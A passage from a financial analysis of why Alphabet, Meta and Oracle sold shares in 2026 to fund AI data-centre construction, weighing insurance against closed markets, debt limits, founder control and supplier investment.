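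Investors who bought Alphabet shares because they took the June sale as a sign of confidence have not made money. The shares fell even though demand grew about as fast as the managers said. Investors seem to have worried more about whether Alphabet would make enough money from its customers than about whether customers would come.

### Why Berkshire bought

Thompson thinks Berkshire's $10 billion may be useful mainly as a signal that Berkshire endorsed the spending and that Alphabet would use every available source of money. The purchase took less than 3% of Berkshire's $373 billion in cash.

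Thompson also suggests a motive for Berkshire that has little to do with whether the shares were cheap. A company with that much cash, and $25 billion more coming in each year, struggles to find businesses large enough to absorb it. Berkshire had used the profits of See's, a small candy company that needed almost no capital, to help it expand into businesses that need a lot, such as the BNSF railway. He suggests that Greg Abel, who had succeeded Warren Buffett as chief executive, was repeating the strategy by investing in Alphabet. If so, the purchase partly reflects Berkshire's shortage of alternatives and is weaker evidence that an expert had examined Alphabet and found the price right. At $293 a share, the new Alphabet shares Berkshire had bought were worth about $1.6 billion less than it had paid.

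### What lenders would bear

Alphabet's explanation for the sale focused more on debt than on its share price. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company aimed "to maintain one of the strongest balance sheets in the world" and would fund its investments with a balance of cash flow, debt and the share sale. She called the sale a "proactive move", which fits the insurance and debt-avoidance explanations equally well. Companies are unlikely to say they sold shares because the price was high, so the omission is little evidence against that motive.

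Lenders had not turned Alphabet away, but it had already gone well beyond its home market to borrow. Its debt was spread over six major currencies, and in May it sold its first yen bonds, worth ¥576.5 billion. A company usually borrows abroad either because it is cheaper or because investors at home are nearing the limit of what they will lend it. A bond fund that may lend at most 2% of its money to any one borrower, for example, has to stop buying when it reaches that limit, however safe the borrower is.

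In late November Reuters reported, under the headline *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, that the largest cloud companies were on track to sell over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of it could spread. If Alphabet had borrowed its $50 billion instead of selling shares, it would have added about a sixth to that total. The warning came after both share sales, but it describes conditions that a finance chief could already see in the summer. Selling shares also let Alphabet and Meta raise money from investors who were partly different from the bond funds.

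The Bank also said that share prices looked stretched and depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expected. This matters for the insurance explanation because a disappointment about AI would probably close the share and debt markets at once, so a company couldn't fall back on one when the other closed.

If Alphabet's managers meant to raise spending by anything like 50% in 2027, the cash table puts the company much closer to the laundry that is certain to need outside money than to the one that probably won't, even with $127 billion in the bank. For the laundry that is certain to need money, a 6% chance of a shut market was enough to justify selling shares early, and a 6% chance of a serious AI slump within a year is not an alarmist guess.

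An AI slump would also reduce the need for new data centres, but Alphabet would still have to honour many of its $1.08 trillion in commitments.

Meta's forward sale is the clearest example of insurance in either package. Meta fixed nearly the whole price in October 2026 and can wait until November 2027 for the money, by which time it would be nearly out of cash, according to the cash table. Waiting also means that Meta doesn't have to hold $25 billion before it needs it, which saves about $400 million over 13 months at the 1.5% yearly cost of idle cash in Bolton, Chen and Wang's model. But the contract would be just as useful to a company that wanted to sell shares while their price was high. Only Meta's later spending can distinguish between the two motives, and little of that spending had happened by the end of 2026.

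Meta had a clearer reason than Alphabet to avoid further borrowing. At the end of 2025 its cash exceeded its long-term debt by $23 billion, but by June the difference was under $7 billion. If Meta had borrowed another $37.5 billion instead of selling shares, its long-term debt would have risen from $84 billion in June to about $121 billion, roughly double the figure at the end of 2025, with most of a very expensive construction programme still to come.

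### Founders' votes and suppliers' money

Founders often resist selling shares because each new voting share weakens their control. Non-voting shares avoid this problem. Alphabet has long had non-voting Class C shares, and it sold them alongside its voting shares in June. In January 2027, Meta will give shareholders one new non-voting share for each share they hold, which works like a two-for-one split. It can then sell more non-voting shares. A special committee of independent directors recommended the change.

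Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, holds about 61% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If Meta sold the whole $60 billion as ordinary voting shares at $620, it would add about 97 million votes to the more than five billion that already exist, and his portion of the votes would fall to about 60%. It would take ten sales of that size to bring him near half. So Meta does not need non-voting shares to protect his control during the programme it has outlined. They matter if Meta expects to keep selling shares for many years, or if Zuckerberg wants to sell some of his own.

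Founder control removes one obstacle to selling shares but gives no reason to sell them. It is more relevant to the theory that managers like having money to spend. Shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg, and many of them disliked Meta's recent spending on Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, from which it is now moving money to AI. If investors had feared waste above all, they should have reacted worse to Meta's sale than to Alphabet's. Their reaction to Meta's sale was milder, both as a percentage and relative to the money raised, although the warning they had the previous week may account for some of that.

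Suppliers have started to buy shares as well. On 27 October Wallstreetcn, the Chinese site that published 杨's report, said that Nvidia planned to invest $3 billion in Meta and work more closely with it on Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Nvidia sells Meta chips for its data centres, so some of that money would return to Nvidia as orders.

Nvidia's knowledge of chip demand doesn't necessarily make its purchase better certification than Berkshire's, because Nvidia gains from Meta's spending whether or not the shares are worth their price. Suppose the $3 billion of shares were 20% too expensive, so that Nvidia overpaid by $500 million. If the deal brought in $1 billion of extra orders and Nvidia kept half of that as profit, it would break even. Nvidia could therefore have reason to buy even if it thought the shares were overpriced. The purchase is also small, equal to about eight days of Meta's capital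 expenditure in 2026.

### Oracle's debt

Oracle, a database company that now builds AI data centres on a large scale, sold shares under pressure from debt. In February 2026 it announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half from bonds and half from ordinary shares and convertible preferred stock, including an at-the-market programme of up to $20 billion. It said it wanted to keep an investment-grade credit rating.

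Oracle owed more than $100 billion, about five times its operating cash flow of a little over $20 billion a year. Lenders and rating agencies were watching that ratio, so Oracle had an ordinary reason to sell shares that requires no theory about signals or high share prices. Alphabet's debt in June was just over $100 billion, about 0.6 times its operating cash flow, and Meta's ratio was similar.

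Alphabet would have to owe about $850 billion to be in Oracle's position. That level of debt is distant only if spending stops growing. Alphabet's shortfall in the cash table is about $130 billion for 2027 alone. If it borrowed that much every year and its cash flow did not grow, its debt would reach about $850 billion in under six years.
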